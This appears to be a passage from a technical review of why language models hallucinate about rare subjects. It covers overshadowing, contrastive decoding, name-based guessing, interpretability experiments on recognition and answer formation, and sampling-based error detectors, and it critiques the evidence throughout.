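If a model has ignored a word in the question, deleting that word should hardly change its answer. Zhang and colleagues built a method called CoDA on this idea. It masks words in the prompt one after another and compares the model's probabilities for the next word with and without each of them. Where the two sets of probabilities are too similar, it treats the masked word as overshadowed. It then favours answers that the word made more likely, by scoring each candidate *y* as

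log *p*(*y* | full prompt) − log *p*(*y* | prompt with the word masked).

In one of their examples, a model is asked for a famous African researcher in machine learning and answers Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian. Suppose the model gives Bengio a probability of 30% and an African researcher 10%, but would give them 40% and 1% without the word *African*. If the model picks the most likely answer, it says Bengio. But the word *African* has cut his probability by a quarter and raised the African researcher's tenfold, so CoDA picks the African researcher. The counterfactual method for images uses the same kind of subtraction.

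Subtraction can also promote a bad answer, because it ranks candidates only by the ratio between their two probabilities. A candidate whose probability rose from 0.4% to 5% would outrank both researchers. CoDA drops candidates with less than a hundredth of the top candidate's probability, but this one would pass that cutoff.

Zhang and colleagues tested CoDA on Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B. The figures are the percentages of exactly correct answers:

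| Task | Llama-2 | With CoDA | Mistral | With CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sequences with a rare pattern | 20.8 | 46.8 | 21.6 | 49.5 |
| Dates of invented events | 41.4 | 65.0 | 39.5 | 61.2 |
| Proverbs that must end in an unusual word | 28.8 | 41.9 | 31.3 | 42.5 |
| Passages in which a familiar name has been swapped | 8.5 | 26.8 | 12.6 | 27.7 |

CoDA produces large gains without retraining, so the models must have learned more about the rare patterns than their usual answers show. But in three of the four rows, more than half the answers were still wrong, and CoDA helped less as the frequency ratio grew. It also can't supply a fact the model never learned. If nothing in training connected any African researcher with machine learning, masking *African* would have little useful effect on the probabilities.

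### Whether larger models overshadow more

Zhang and colleagues argue that larger models compress information more efficiently and so lose more of the distinctions between rare facts and common ones. This seems to conflict with evidence that larger models know more rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that BLOOM's accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose almost exactly linearly with the logarithm of its size. At that rate, they estimated, a model would need roughly a quadrillion parameters to do well on such questions.

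Recent evidence on model size is less direct. Among the ten models with published sizes that Giordano and Razniewski tested, larger ones generally scored better on a measure that combines precision and recall (the correlation between score and the logarithm of size was 0.81). Google's Gemma 3 scored 0.093 with 4 billion parameters, 0.203 with 12 billion and 0.224 with 27 billion. Most of the subjects were fairly obscure, but the scores are not broken down by popularity. In *LMEnt*'s small models, size made little difference to performance on the rarest facts.

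The claim that larger models overshadow more is harder to support when the comparison stays within one family of models. The 2024 experiments report these relative hallucination rates for Pythia models trained on random sequences:

| Pythia size | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 46.6% | 74.2% | 92.6% | 95.8% | 77.3% |
| 410 million | 57.4% | 76.3% | 88.8% | 92.4% | 78.7% |
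| 1 billion | 38.9% | 80.3% | 94.7% | 99.5% | 78.4% |
| 1.4 billion | 66.3% | 71.1% | 87.8% | 88.2% | 78.4% |
| 2.8 billion | 63.4% | 85.1% | 87.0% | 92.7% | 82.1% |

The average hardly changes between 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. At ratios of 50:1 and 100:1, the largest model had a lower rate than the smallest. The trend looks much clearer with the 7-billion-parameter Llama and Mistral models included, which averaged about 90%, but they come from other developers and differ from Pythia in more than size.

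The mathematical argument in the 2025 paper is also inconclusive. It gives an upper limit on a model's error for the common facts, and the limit falls as those facts become more frequent or the prompts longer. One term in it is √(log(1/δ)/2*m*), where *m* is the number of common examples and δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. With 100 times as many common examples, this term is a tenth as large. But a lower error on common facts does not by itself imply more errors on rare ones, and the argument doesn't include model size as a variable.

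Both claims about size can be true, because a rare prompt can get the correct answer, the common answer or some other wrong answer. For example, a small model might produce these in 10%, 30% and 60% of cases, and a large one in 30%, 50% and 20%. The large model would give the correct answer three times as often but also make more overshadowing errors, because it would give fewer other wrong answers. The two kinds of test also differ in that a quiz question about a rare fact seldom has a nearly identical counterpart with a more common answer, whereas every rare prompt in the overshadowing experiments has one. A better test would report all three shares for several sizes of one model family, and include models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

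### Wrong answers when the facts are known

A model may also give the wrong answer about a person even when it can state the facts that rule that answer out. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested for this with a question set called TrapQA. Its larger part, Scientist QA, has 2,925 questions, each of which names two similar scientists and gives a short biography that broadly fits both, followed by a fact that rules one of them out. One example describes a physicist and university teacher who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity. The candidates are Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, and a model that overlooks the word *not* may choose Einstein.

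The long biography consists of shared words and the decisive fact is short. This combination produced the most overshadowing in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Hu and colleagues tested four models in two settings each, without web access. Error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The models could compare two scientists when the prompt included both full profiles. In that case, none of the eight configurations had an error rate above 3.38%, and six made no errors.

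Hu and colleagues asked about the facts separately to find out whether the models lacked them. Each question came with two probes, one on whether the decisive fact rules out the wrong scientist and one on whether it is compatible with the right one.

| Model and setting | Error rate | Both probes correct | Error rate when both probes correct | Share of errors with both probes correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
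| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.90% | 76.3% | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.22% | 86.3% | 2.6% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.23% | 59.5% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.56% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.50% | 97.1% | 2.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.15% | 97.7% | 2.6% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.76% | 85.5% | 7.9% | 57.6% |
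| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.26% | 87.0% | 6.3% | 53.0% |

With low thinking, Claude answered both probes correctly for about three-quarters of the questions and still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. Hu and colleagues conclude that many errors come from failing to use facts that the model can state. More thinking greatly reduced the errors of Claude and DeepSeek, which fits this explanation, but it barely helped GPT-5.2 and slightly hurt Gemini. (Gemini also helped to write the questions, so its low error rates may not be comparable with the others.)

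Lucky guesses on the probes could account for some of these cases. If a model lacked one of the two facts every time it picked the wrong scientist, and guessed that fact's probe correctly half the time, as with a yes-or-no question, half its errors would appear to happen despite knowledge. If it lacked both facts, a quarter would. The actual shares range from 36% to 80%, so luck is unlikely to explain everything, but it might explain a good part of the middle of that range. Asking each probe several times in different words would help to separate knowledge from luck.

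Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to competition between associations. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two candidates are the odds before reading the question multiplied by how many times better the question fits one than the other. If physics questions are 20 times as likely to be about Einstein as about Fermi, and this question fits Fermi 100 times as well, the odds are 5 to 1 for Fermi. Hu and colleagues derive their result by assuming that the content of the prompt doesn't change the odds, which leaves them at 20 to 1 for Einstein. Their derivation shows what happens if a model ignores the decisive fact, but it doesn't explain why a model would ignore it.

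In their data, every configuration erred less often when the wrong candidate was the more famous scientist, so the errors don't reflect a general preference for popular answer options. They scored fame using Wikipedia page views, article length and external links. The wrong candidate was more famous in 61.3% of the questions. Claude with low thinking erred on 17.4% of those questions and 34.2% of the rest. A likely reason is that models know more about famous people and can rule them out more easily. A similar, more common subject may therefore be easier to reject when it is listed as an option than when the model has to answer freely, as DeepSeek did when it named Kaplan.

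Hu and colleagues suggest that the model instead follows an association between a person and a particular institution, award or field. That would be close to feature borrowing, since a model might easily confuse which of two similar chemists held a certain post. But Hu and colleagues had access only to the models' answers, not to their training data or internal computation.

The smaller part of TrapQA has 500 questions about everyday situations in which the usual advice is wrong. For example, someone who needs to have a car washed 50 metres away should drive there, because the car has to be at the car wash. A model that recommends walking applies what is true of most short trips to an unusual one. DeepSeek chose the wrong action 36.4% of the time, Claude 16.2%, GPT 8.8% and Gemini 3.6%. Each question contains everything needed for the right answer, just as the picture of the dog shows the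 fifth leg. The questions were filtered and deliberately altered, so these rates are a poor guide to how often such errors happen in ordinary use.

### Guessing from names

A person's name makes it easy for a model to infer facts about them that it has not learned. *E-BERT* (Poerner et al., 2019) examined this in BERT, an early Google model trained to fill in missing words. BERT did well on a test of factual knowledge, but names suggested some of the answers, such as that the writer Fulvio Tomizza used Italian. The researchers asked BERT which language each first name and surname was common in, and removed a question if either answer pointed to the correct one. This removed 63% of the questions about the language a person used, 58% of those about native language and 56% of those about nationality.

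A removed question doesn't prove that BERT relied on the name, because it might also have learned about Tomizza in training. Relying on names also produces errors. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on the model, notes that BERT predicted that people with Italian-sounding names were Italian even when they weren't.

The guess is still a good one when people with the same name usually share the feature. *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?* (2020) illustrates the general point with pigeons. A model that has learned that several other birds fly can infer that pigeons fly without memorising the fact. The paper's experiments suggested that BERT learned facts more easily when they fitted such a pattern. Nationality fits one because families and communities share names. Birthdays are unrelated to names, so a model that fills in an unknown birthday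 from a namesake has almost no chance of being right.

Inoshita (2026), in *Who Does This Name Remind You of?*, predicts a person's nationality by borrowing it from public figures with similar names. Given a name, GPT-4.1-mini lists up to four politicians, scientists or other public figures with the same or a very similar name, and up to four athletes or entertainers. The most common nationality among them becomes the answer. If the model lists nobody, which happened for about 18% of the names, it guesses the nationality directly. The method chose the right nationality out of 99 for 81.7% of the names, compared with 77.6% for the best method that reasoned from the name itself. In a separate test, removing the step that lists namesakes lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 75.0%.

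Some of that success probably comes from recall rather than inference. The method correctly identified Santokh Singh Matharu as Kenyan and Natalie Cook as Australian, although most people called Santokh Singh have Indian roots and nothing about the name Natalie Cook suggests Australia. An Australian called Natalie Cook won an Olympic gold medal in beach volleyball, and the instructions allowed the model to list people with exactly the given name, so it may have recalled the person it was asked about. Inoshita could check this by removing anyone with the same full name from the vote.

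The errors show borrowing more clearly, because the wrong nationality could not have come from facts about the person. The method often classed Taiwanese people as Chinese, Belarusians as Russian and Welsh people as British. The test counts "British" as an error for someone Welsh, though it is hardly wrong. In each pair, the wrong answer is a larger group with similar names. The method also classed Guillermo Cerda, a Mexican, as Chilean, and Riad Hammadou, an Algerian, as French. Inoshita attributes such errors to famous namesakes from the other country.

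Inoshita also reports that the method copes well with rare nationalities. Its accuracy is 83.9% for the most common third of nationalities and 79.6% for the least common third. But the dataset has between 500 and 800 names for every nationality, so the rare ones are hardly rarer than the common ones. Borrowing depends more on how often each nationality appears in GPT-4.1-mini's training data, which these counts don't measure.

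In *When the Text Is Silent*, models usually linked names that nearly matched a celebrity's to that celebrity. This does not mean that they mistook one person for the other, because the form they filled in had a field for noting a resemblance. A later stage tested whether the celebrity's features carried over. The models read short texts about ordinary people with celebrities' names, or names close to them, and had to label each person's occupation, age and country using only the text. One text said that Sheryl Crow liked long walks and kept a small vegetable garden.

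When the text didn't mention a person's occupation, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the occupation of a celebrity with exactly the same name 17.0% of the time. For names one letter away from a celebrity's, it added unsupported labels about 1% of the time, and sharing only a first name or surname had no effect. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never filled in a celebrity's occupation, age or country. None of the three models used the celebrity's details when the text contradicted them. The models had instructions to answer "cannot determine" when the text gave no evidence, so borrowing may be more common in ordinary conversation. Offering GPT-5.6 Luna a bonus for specific answers raised its rate of borrowing occupations from 17.0% to 29.3%.

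When a text used a celebrity's name but didn't give the information to be labeled, 98.6% of the specific labels GPT-5.6 Luna gave were true of the celebrity. They could still be wrong for the person in the text. Most people who write about Sheryl Crow mean the singer, so filling in her occupation will usually be right, but in a list of job applicants the name may well belong to someone else. Adding a sentence saying that the person might share a name with a public figure, and was not that figure, eliminated the unsupported labels for occupation, age and country.

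## How a language model gets from a category to a specific answer

The studies of language models so far mostly compared answers. Researchers can also record and change the numbers inside a model while it processes a question. Some of these experiments show how a model arrives at a kind of answer before the specific answer. In others, researchers look for the signal that separates familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones. Together, the experiments suggest one way feature borrowing could happen, although few were designed to study rare subjects.

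### One question, layer by layer

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers, called a *hidden state*, for each token. The hidden states pass through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3-8B). In each layer, *attention* copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a *feed-forward network* then transforms each token's hidden state separately. The model predicts the next token from the last token's hidden state after the final layer.

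*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) summarises a three-step account of how a model completes a prompt such as "The capital of France is". The early layers add facts about France to the hidden state of the token *France*. Attention in the middle layers carries this information to the last token, *is*. The upper layers then extract the answer, Paris.

*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) measured the layer at which each part of a question begins to determine the model's answer. It used *activation patching*, which copies a hidden state from one prompt into another and checks whether the answer changes. Suppose the receiving prompt asks for the capital of France. If copying in the last token's hidden state from a prompt about the language of France changes the answer to "French", that state determined the kind of fact. If a state copied from a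 prompt about the capital of Japan changes the answer to "Tokyo", it determined the specific answer. In Llama-3-8B, the first kind of copy worked more than 40% of the time from layer 10, and the second kind only from layer 20.

A harder test copies the state from a prompt about the language of Japan, which differs from the original prompt in both the country and the kind of fact requested. At the best middle layer of each model, this produced answers like "French" 79% to 86% of the time and answers like "Japanese" at most 11% of the time. At that layer, the last token's state specified that the answer should be a language but not yet which one.

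Information about the country was available throughout, at first in the hidden state of the country's name. Replacing the hidden state of *France* with that of *Japan* changed the answer 90% to 100% of the time in the early and middle layers, though in the very first layers this does little more than replace the word. In the late layers, it changed the answer only 2% to 4% of the time, because the information had already moved to the last token.

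In all four models that Agarwal tested, which had roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, the category of the answer appeared before the specific answer. The gap between them was 10 to 16 layers with a 40% threshold and 4 to 10 layers with a 50% threshold, so the order is more certain than the size of the gap.

The part of the model that supplies the facts varies more. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) locates recall in the early feed-forward networks of most GPT-family models and Llama 3.1-8B, but in the early attention layers of most Qwen models. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) argues that the layers involved need not be adjacent and can duplicate each other's work. The three steps are therefore a simplification.

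### An irrelevant sentence that changes the answer

A language model can take the kind of answer from one part of a prompt and its specific content from another. *Stochastic Chameleons* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) showed this by putting an unrelated sentence before each of its prompts, which covered 39 types of fact, such as the original language of a film or the continent an island belongs to. Llama-3-8B completed "The original language of A Secret was" with "French", but with "Japanese" when a sentence about Honda producing the Honda Civic came first. The second answer is still a language, as the question requires, but it reflects the car's association with Japan.

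The full experiment paired each of about 27,600 prompts with about 3,900 sentences. The added sentence changed 38.3% of Llama-3-8B's answers, but accuracy fell only from 47.2% to 43.1%. Most of the changes therefore either replaced one wrong answer with another or cancelled out, with some answers becoming correct as others became wrong.

One of their examples looks more like filling a gap. The model answered "Alpha" when asked which continent Alpha Island is part of, so it probably had no useful information about the island. It answered "Asia" when the question followed a sentence about a Buddhist kingdom, and "Europe" when the question followed one about Switzerland.

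Cheng and colleagues measured how often this pattern occurs by annotating 500 candidate answers that were among a model's top three with the added sentence but not among its top ten without it. Of these, 81.6% reflected a feature of the added sentence, 84.4% belonged to the right class of answer, and 71.0% did both. The 81.6% figure is high partly because they selected candidates that the sentence had promoted. The 71.0% figure is close to the 69% expected if the two properties were independent, which fits the idea that the question sets the class and the sentence separately supplies the feature.

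Annotators can also find coincidental connections, since a car or a composer has many features. Cheng and colleagues checked for this by pairing each of 100 sentences with 100 questions that called for the same class of answer. Each sentence was strongly associated with its own candidate across different questions, which coincidence would not produce.

These models had been trained only to continue text, and in most documents a sentence is related to the one before it. A mention of Honda is therefore weak evidence that the next sentence concerns Japan, so using it makes some sense. Model size made little difference, as the added sentence supplied the top answer in about 25% of cases for Llama-3-8B and 24% for the 70-billion-parameter version.

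### Two answers in competition

Cheng and colleagues then examined the models' layers with the *logit lens*. This technique applies the model's last step, which turns a hidden state into a prediction, to the hidden states of earlier layers. In one Llama-3-8B example, the top prediction in layers 16 to 19 was often "languages". "English" first appeared at layer 20 and took over at layer 24, and "Japanese" replaced it only in the last layer. On average over many prompts, the class also rose in the predictions before the specific answers did.

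The logit lens shows that "languages" can be read from a hidden state, but this doesn't prove that the model uses it to reach "Japanese". Agarwal's experiments are stronger evidence that it does, because copying the state changed the answer.

To find out where the competing answers came from, Cheng and colleagues added random noise to the tokens of either the irrelevant sentence or the question's subject, then restored the original hidden states one at a time to see which ones brought each answer back. The model combined information about the question's subject starting around layer 8, while information from the irrelevant sentence reached the last token starting around layer 17. Both pathways, which they call circuits, were active whichever answer the model gave. The model computed both "French" and "Japanese", and the stronger pathway determined the output.

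They tested this by blocking attention from the last token to the irrelevant sentence in layers 17 and 24. Of 1,000 prompts in which the sentence's answer had been more probable, 465 switched to the question's answer. The average probability of the sentence's answer fell by 12.4 percentage points, to 13.1%. Doing the same in two random layers lowered it by only 4.5 points. They blocked whole layers and left individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention step, for later work.

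The opposite test blocked the question in cases where its answer had won, and this changed 225 of 1,000 answers. The probability of the question's answer fell by 8.4 points on average, compared with 5.7 points for random layers. These two layers therefore seem important for the irrelevant sentence, but there is weaker evidence that they are special for the question.

In all these cases, as in the experiment with disguised languages, the borrowed feature came from the prompt and not from training. What a model learned about the rare target might compete in the same way with what it learned about a common neighbour, but that is an inference from these experiments.

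Here, *class* means the kind of answer, such as a language, not the kind of subject, such as French films. The model forms the class early, which explains why a wrong answer is still a language, but not why the model chooses the language of a similar film over any other.

### Recognising a subject

A model can also decline to answer, and whether it does seems to depend partly on whether it recognises the subject. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of recognition in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They used *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that break a hidden state into many components called *latents*, only a few of which are active at a time. Many latents correspond to a concept that people can identify.

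Ferrando and colleagues asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a subject as known if a model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some latents were active almost only for known subjects and others almost only for unknown ones. In Gemma 2 2B, a latent of the first kind responded to the film *12 Angry Men* and one of the second kind to the non-existent "20 Angry Men".

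They then changed these signals by adding a multiple of a latent's direction to the hidden state, a method called *steering*. Strengthening the unknown-subject latent made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown subjects, and could also make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-subject latent made the model invent details about a player who doesn't exist. The unknown-subject latent also reduced attention to the subject's name in the heads that normally carry facts to the end of the prompt, so the signal may affect recall as well as refusal.

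The experiment left out subjects that fell between known and unknown. These subjects matter most for feature borrowing, because a model may recognise one and still lack the fact in question.

Fine-tuning left Claude 3.5 Haiku with signals for declining to answer that are active by default, and recognising a name suppresses them. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Latents associated with known names were weakly active, and strongly suppressing them could make the model decline. The answer was plausible for a researcher in that field, so the model may have borrowed it from similar researchers, but one case isn't enough to tell how common this is.

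### How much the recognition signal matters

Steering can push a signal far beyond any value it takes on ordinary prompts. Ferrando and colleagues added changes about twice as large as the hidden state. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) repeated the experiment and then tried more realistic values.

The original result held up. Strong steering with the unknown-subject latent raised the share of questions that Gemma 2 2B declined to answer from 33% to 79%. But when Che and Li set the latent to a value near the top of its normal range, and changed it only at the end of the subject's name, the share rose by 1.5 points, which was too small to distinguish from no effect. An extreme value at the same place raised the share by 12 points.

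They also matched questions about known subjects with questions about unknown ones and swapped the signal between them. *Installing* means copying its value from the unknown subject into the prompt about the known one, which should make the model decline more often. *Removing* means the reverse. Besides the two latents, they tested a *direction*, the average difference between the hidden states of known and unknown subjects. The percentages are shares of the natural difference in how often the model declined:

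| Signal | Produced by installing | Eliminated by removing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, unknown-subject latent | 12% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, known-subject latent | 5% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 2B, direction | 27% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direction | 89% | 7% |

Neither latent had an effect clearly different from zero. In Llama, installing the direction nearly produced the normal rate of declining, but removing it had little effect, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information. So a recognition signal probably influences refusals, but a single latent captures little of it.

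Another of their tests varied the familiarity of the name while keeping the subject the same. Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when questions used a common name, such as *Battlefield Play4Free*, than when they used a rare one, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole hidden state from the common name into the rare-name prompt raised accuracy by 10.6 points, but copying only the known-subject latent lowered it by 0.2 points. The facts, or the means of retrieving them, were in the rest of the hidden state.

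*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that a model can detect an unfamiliar subject and still answer. Gemma 2 2B's hidden states separated real subjects from invented ones perfectly, although names like "Norlandia" make that easy. Yet adding the average difference between the two groups to the hidden state made the model invent more answers. A direction built from words that typically begin cautious replies reduced invented answers from about 70% to about 40%.

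Steering worked in both directions in a newer model, Gemma-4-12B. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) reports that steering raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 24% to 100% for well-known Polish subjects, and lowered it from 73% to zero for unknown ones. Che and Li's objection applies here too, since a large effect from steering doesn't show how much the signal matters at ordinary values. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026), which covers questions with no valid answer, found that the effects of steering varied between models.

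### A hypothesis about rare subjects

One hypothesis combines these findings. A rare target's name seems familiar enough that the model doesn't decline to answer. The question determines what kind of answer the model gives. Because the model has learned little about the target itself, features of the target's category or of a similar, more common thing determine which answer of that kind it gives.

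*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that several mechanisms each add to the scores of possible answers. If so, a model can borrow a feature from more common, similar things without any special fault. Suppose a model is asked for the birthplace of a writer with a Swedish name who was born in Finland. The question adds 4 points to every country, and the name adds 2 to Sweden. Facts about the writer add 6 points to Finland if the writer is well known, but only 0.5 if the writer is obscure. Each point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. For the obscure writer, Sweden has 6 points and Finland has 4.5, so the model is more likely to answer Sweden.

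For the well-known writer, Finland scores 10 points and Sweden 6, so the odds are about 55 to 1 in favour of Finland. For the obscure one, Sweden scores 6 and Finland 4.5, so the odds are about 4.5 to 1 in favour of Sweden. The model does the same computation in both cases. The 4 points from the question rule out answers that are not countries, but they don't affect the choice between Sweden and Finland.

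Setting the class is the best-supported step in the hypothesis, because Agarwal changed the class directly in four models. The evidence is more mixed on whether rare subjects register as familiar. Brzezinka tested 12 models on 1,200 real Polish people and places, from obscure to famous, and 240 invented ones. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained on hidden states, separated real subjects from invented ones in every model family. In models with extra training on Polish text, the probe's familiarity score also rose with popularity. In Gemma-4 and Qwen3, the score hardly varied with popularity, so obscure subjects scored about as high as famous ones.

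Qwen3-14B fits the hypothesis well. It did not decline questions about these subjects, yet only 16% of its answers were correct even for the most popular tenth of them. But Brzezinka did not check whether the wrong answers matched similar, better-known subjects. A probe that separates real names from invented ones may also rely on how real a name looks, and the model may not use the information the probe detects.

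Galeone and colleagues found that the output of one attention head in Gemma 2 2B separated common real subjects from obscure ones with an AUROC of 0.993, so at least one model can distinguish the two. A model with such a signal could still answer a question about an obscure subject, because detecting an unfamiliar subject is only loosely linked to declining to answer.

The last step, in which features of the category or a neighbour fill the gap, is the least certain. In *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models*, Bajpai, Masud and Chakraborty (2024) found that Llama-2's predictions approached the right answer in earlier layers for popular subjects than for rare ones. This is consistent with facts about the rare subject contributing only weakly to the answer, but it doesn't show what the model uses instead.

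Cheang and colleagues offer more direct evidence, though it is partly unfavourable. They blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the predictions changed. They classed a wrong answer as *associated* with the subject if its predictions changed more than the average for correct answers, and as *unassociated* otherwise. An example of an associated answer is that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city he has strong connections with, and an example of an unassociated one is that Brenda Johnston, an obscure name, was born in Portland.

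They divided subjects into three groups by Wikipedia page views. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| Type of answer | Least popular | Most popular |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Wrong, associated with the subject | 1% | 14% |
| Wrong, unassociated | 94% | 34% |

Nearly all the answers about the least popular subjects were therefore wrong and depended relatively little on the name. This supports the idea that the subject's own facts contribute little. But if the model were using the name to find similar people, blocking the name should have changed the answer. The model may instead have guessed "Portland" based on birthplaces in general, in which case it was borrowing from a very broad category.

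The result doesn't rule out borrowing from closer neighbours, because the threshold is strict. It is the average for correct answers, so some correct answers must fall below it. A Swedish surname could make "Sweden" a noticeably more likely answer, and that answer would still count as unassociated. Comparing the wrong answers with the apparent origin of each name would show whether this happens.

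Associated errors resemble correct recall inside the model. Existing detectors separated unassociated errors from correct answers with AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.93, but the AUROCs for associated errors were only 0.48 to 0.69. A borrowed answer that depends strongly on the subject's name may be among the hardest to detect from hidden states.

A model may also be able to borrow without a recognition check. GPT-2 XL gave confident answers about made-up people, and a model that never declines to answer doesn't need to recognize the subject first. Recognition would then affect whether a model answers, and the category or neighbour would affect the content of the answer. Some errors about rare subjects may involve neither recognition nor borrowing, because overshadowing can displace a fact that the model has learned.

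### An experiment to test the whole chain

To test the hypothesis, researchers need to control familiarity and knowledge separately, because the two usually rise together. They could train a model on text about invented people from two invented towns, Orlen and Tarsk. Most people in Orlen are glassblowers, and most in Tarsk are beekeepers. For each test person, the text would state the hometown twice and never mention a trade. Half the test people would also appear in 500 uninformative sentences, for example as visitors to a market. Researchers would then use a separate group of people to train the model to decline questions about names it had never encountered.

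When asked for a test person's trade, the model should give the town's usual trade more often for the frequently mentioned people and decline to answer more often for the others. The model has the same evidence about the trades of both groups, so a difference would come from familiarity. If it gave the town's usual trade equally often for both groups, that would suggest it doesn't need to recognize a person to fill in their trade.

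Swapping signals between prompts could then test the internal steps. Copying the recognition signal from a prompt about a frequently mentioned person into one about a rarely mentioned person from Orlen should change a refusal into "glassblower". Copying the part of the hidden state that encodes the hometown from a prompt about someone from Tarsk should change "glassblower" to "beekeeper", without affecting whether the model answers. The reverse swaps should undo both changes. As in Che and Li's tests, the copied values should come from real prompts, because a signal that works only at extreme values would not explain ordinary answers.

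Another group of people could have unusual trades, stated once, five times or 50 times. This would show how much evidence about a person the model needs before it answers with that person's own trade instead of the town's. It would also show whether the model stops borrowing the town's trade as soon as the person's own trade can be read from its hidden state, or continues after it has learned the fact.

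## Whether confidence and repeated sampling reveal a borrowed answer

Many methods for detecting false answers ask a model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning. These methods can miss borrowed answers, because the model can take the same wrong answer from a common, similar thing every time.

The scores for the obscure writer born in Finland show how this could happen. Sweden was ahead by 1.5 points, so if those two countries are the only possible answers, the model answers Sweden 82% of the time, and five samples all give Sweden 37% of the time. If the name were more typically Swedish and added 4 points to Sweden's score instead of 2, the model would answer Sweden 97% of the time, and five samples would all give it 86% of the time, although the model would have no more information about the writer.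 For the well-known writer, whose birthplace the model learned in training, five samples all give Finland 91% of the time. Agreement between samples reflects how far ahead the leading answer is, and a strong neighbour can give a wrong answer nearly as large a lead as a correct answer the model has learned.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan and colleagues (2026) sorted wrong answers by whether they repeat. They asked each of four models every question three times. Two of the models, LLaDA and Dream, are diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill in the words over many steps. The researchers counted a question as an error if all three answers were wrong, and called the error a "ghost" if at least two answers agreed or "flickering" if all three differed.

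In one ghost error, a model answered three times that Masahito Noto plays baseball, but his sport is football. Baseball is very popular in Japan, so the model may have borrowed the answer from better-known Japanese athletes, but the study didn't trace where the errors came from.

These are the AUROCs for disagreement as a warning signal on PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying popularity. The last column is the average of the two AUROCs, weighted by how common each kind of error is:

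| Model | Share of errors that repeat | AUROC, repeating errors | AUROC, varying errors | AUROC, all errors (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 65% | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Dream 7B | 16% | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59% | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.67 |

The detector's overall AUROC of 0.66 combines good performance on a third of the errors with performance close to guessing on the rest. Dream has the highest overall AUROC because few of its errors repeat, even though the detector does worse on each kind of error in Dream than in any other model.

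The gap between the two kinds of error is partly circular, because disagreement between responses is used both to group the errors and to detect them. Darshan and colleagues kept the groups fixed and tried other signals. The gap shrank to between 0.13 and 0.29 when they compared the words of the full responses, and to between 0.08 and 0.26 when they compared the meanings. Both signals still come from the same three responses, so they are not fully independent of the grouping. A stricter test on the diffusion models used only signals from a single response, including when its words became fixed and how confident the model was at that point. The gap was about 0.1 on all three datasets for LLaDA. It was also positive for Dream, but statistically clear on only one dataset. The AUROC for repeating errors in this test was between 0.60 and 0.79, so these errors are harder to detect but can still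 be detected to some extent.

Three samples separate repeating errors from varying ones only roughly. If a model gives one wrong answer to a question half the time and scatters the rest, the question is equally likely to land in either group. The division also depends on the model. Of 347 questions that both LLaDA and Dream got wrong, 181 produced repeating errors in LLaDA and varying ones in Dream, while 17 did the reverse. The two models may have learned different associations, but they also choose words by different procedures, and a less random procedure produces more repetition whatever associations a model has learned.

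### Answers with very high probability

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, studied wrong answers to which a model gives an average probability of at least 95% per token. They compared five base models, trained only to continue text, with versions further trained to follow instructions. On 22,267 questions, the instruction-trained versions gave 10 to 35 times as many of these confident wrong answers.

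The multiples are uncertain because the paper's own counts are inconsistent. In one set of results, Qwen3-8B goes from 50 such errors to 1,768, and in another from 92 to 924. The results also conflict on whether the extra training raised or lowered accuracy. In addition, the multiples don't account for the increase in very confident correct answers. In a version of Llama 3.1 with public training stages, very confident errors rose nearly 14-fold, from 0.28% to 3.83% of all questions, while very confident correct answers rose from 6.5% to 24.6%. The share of very confident answers that were wrong therefore rose from about 4% to 13%, which is a real decline in reliability but much smaller than 14-fold.

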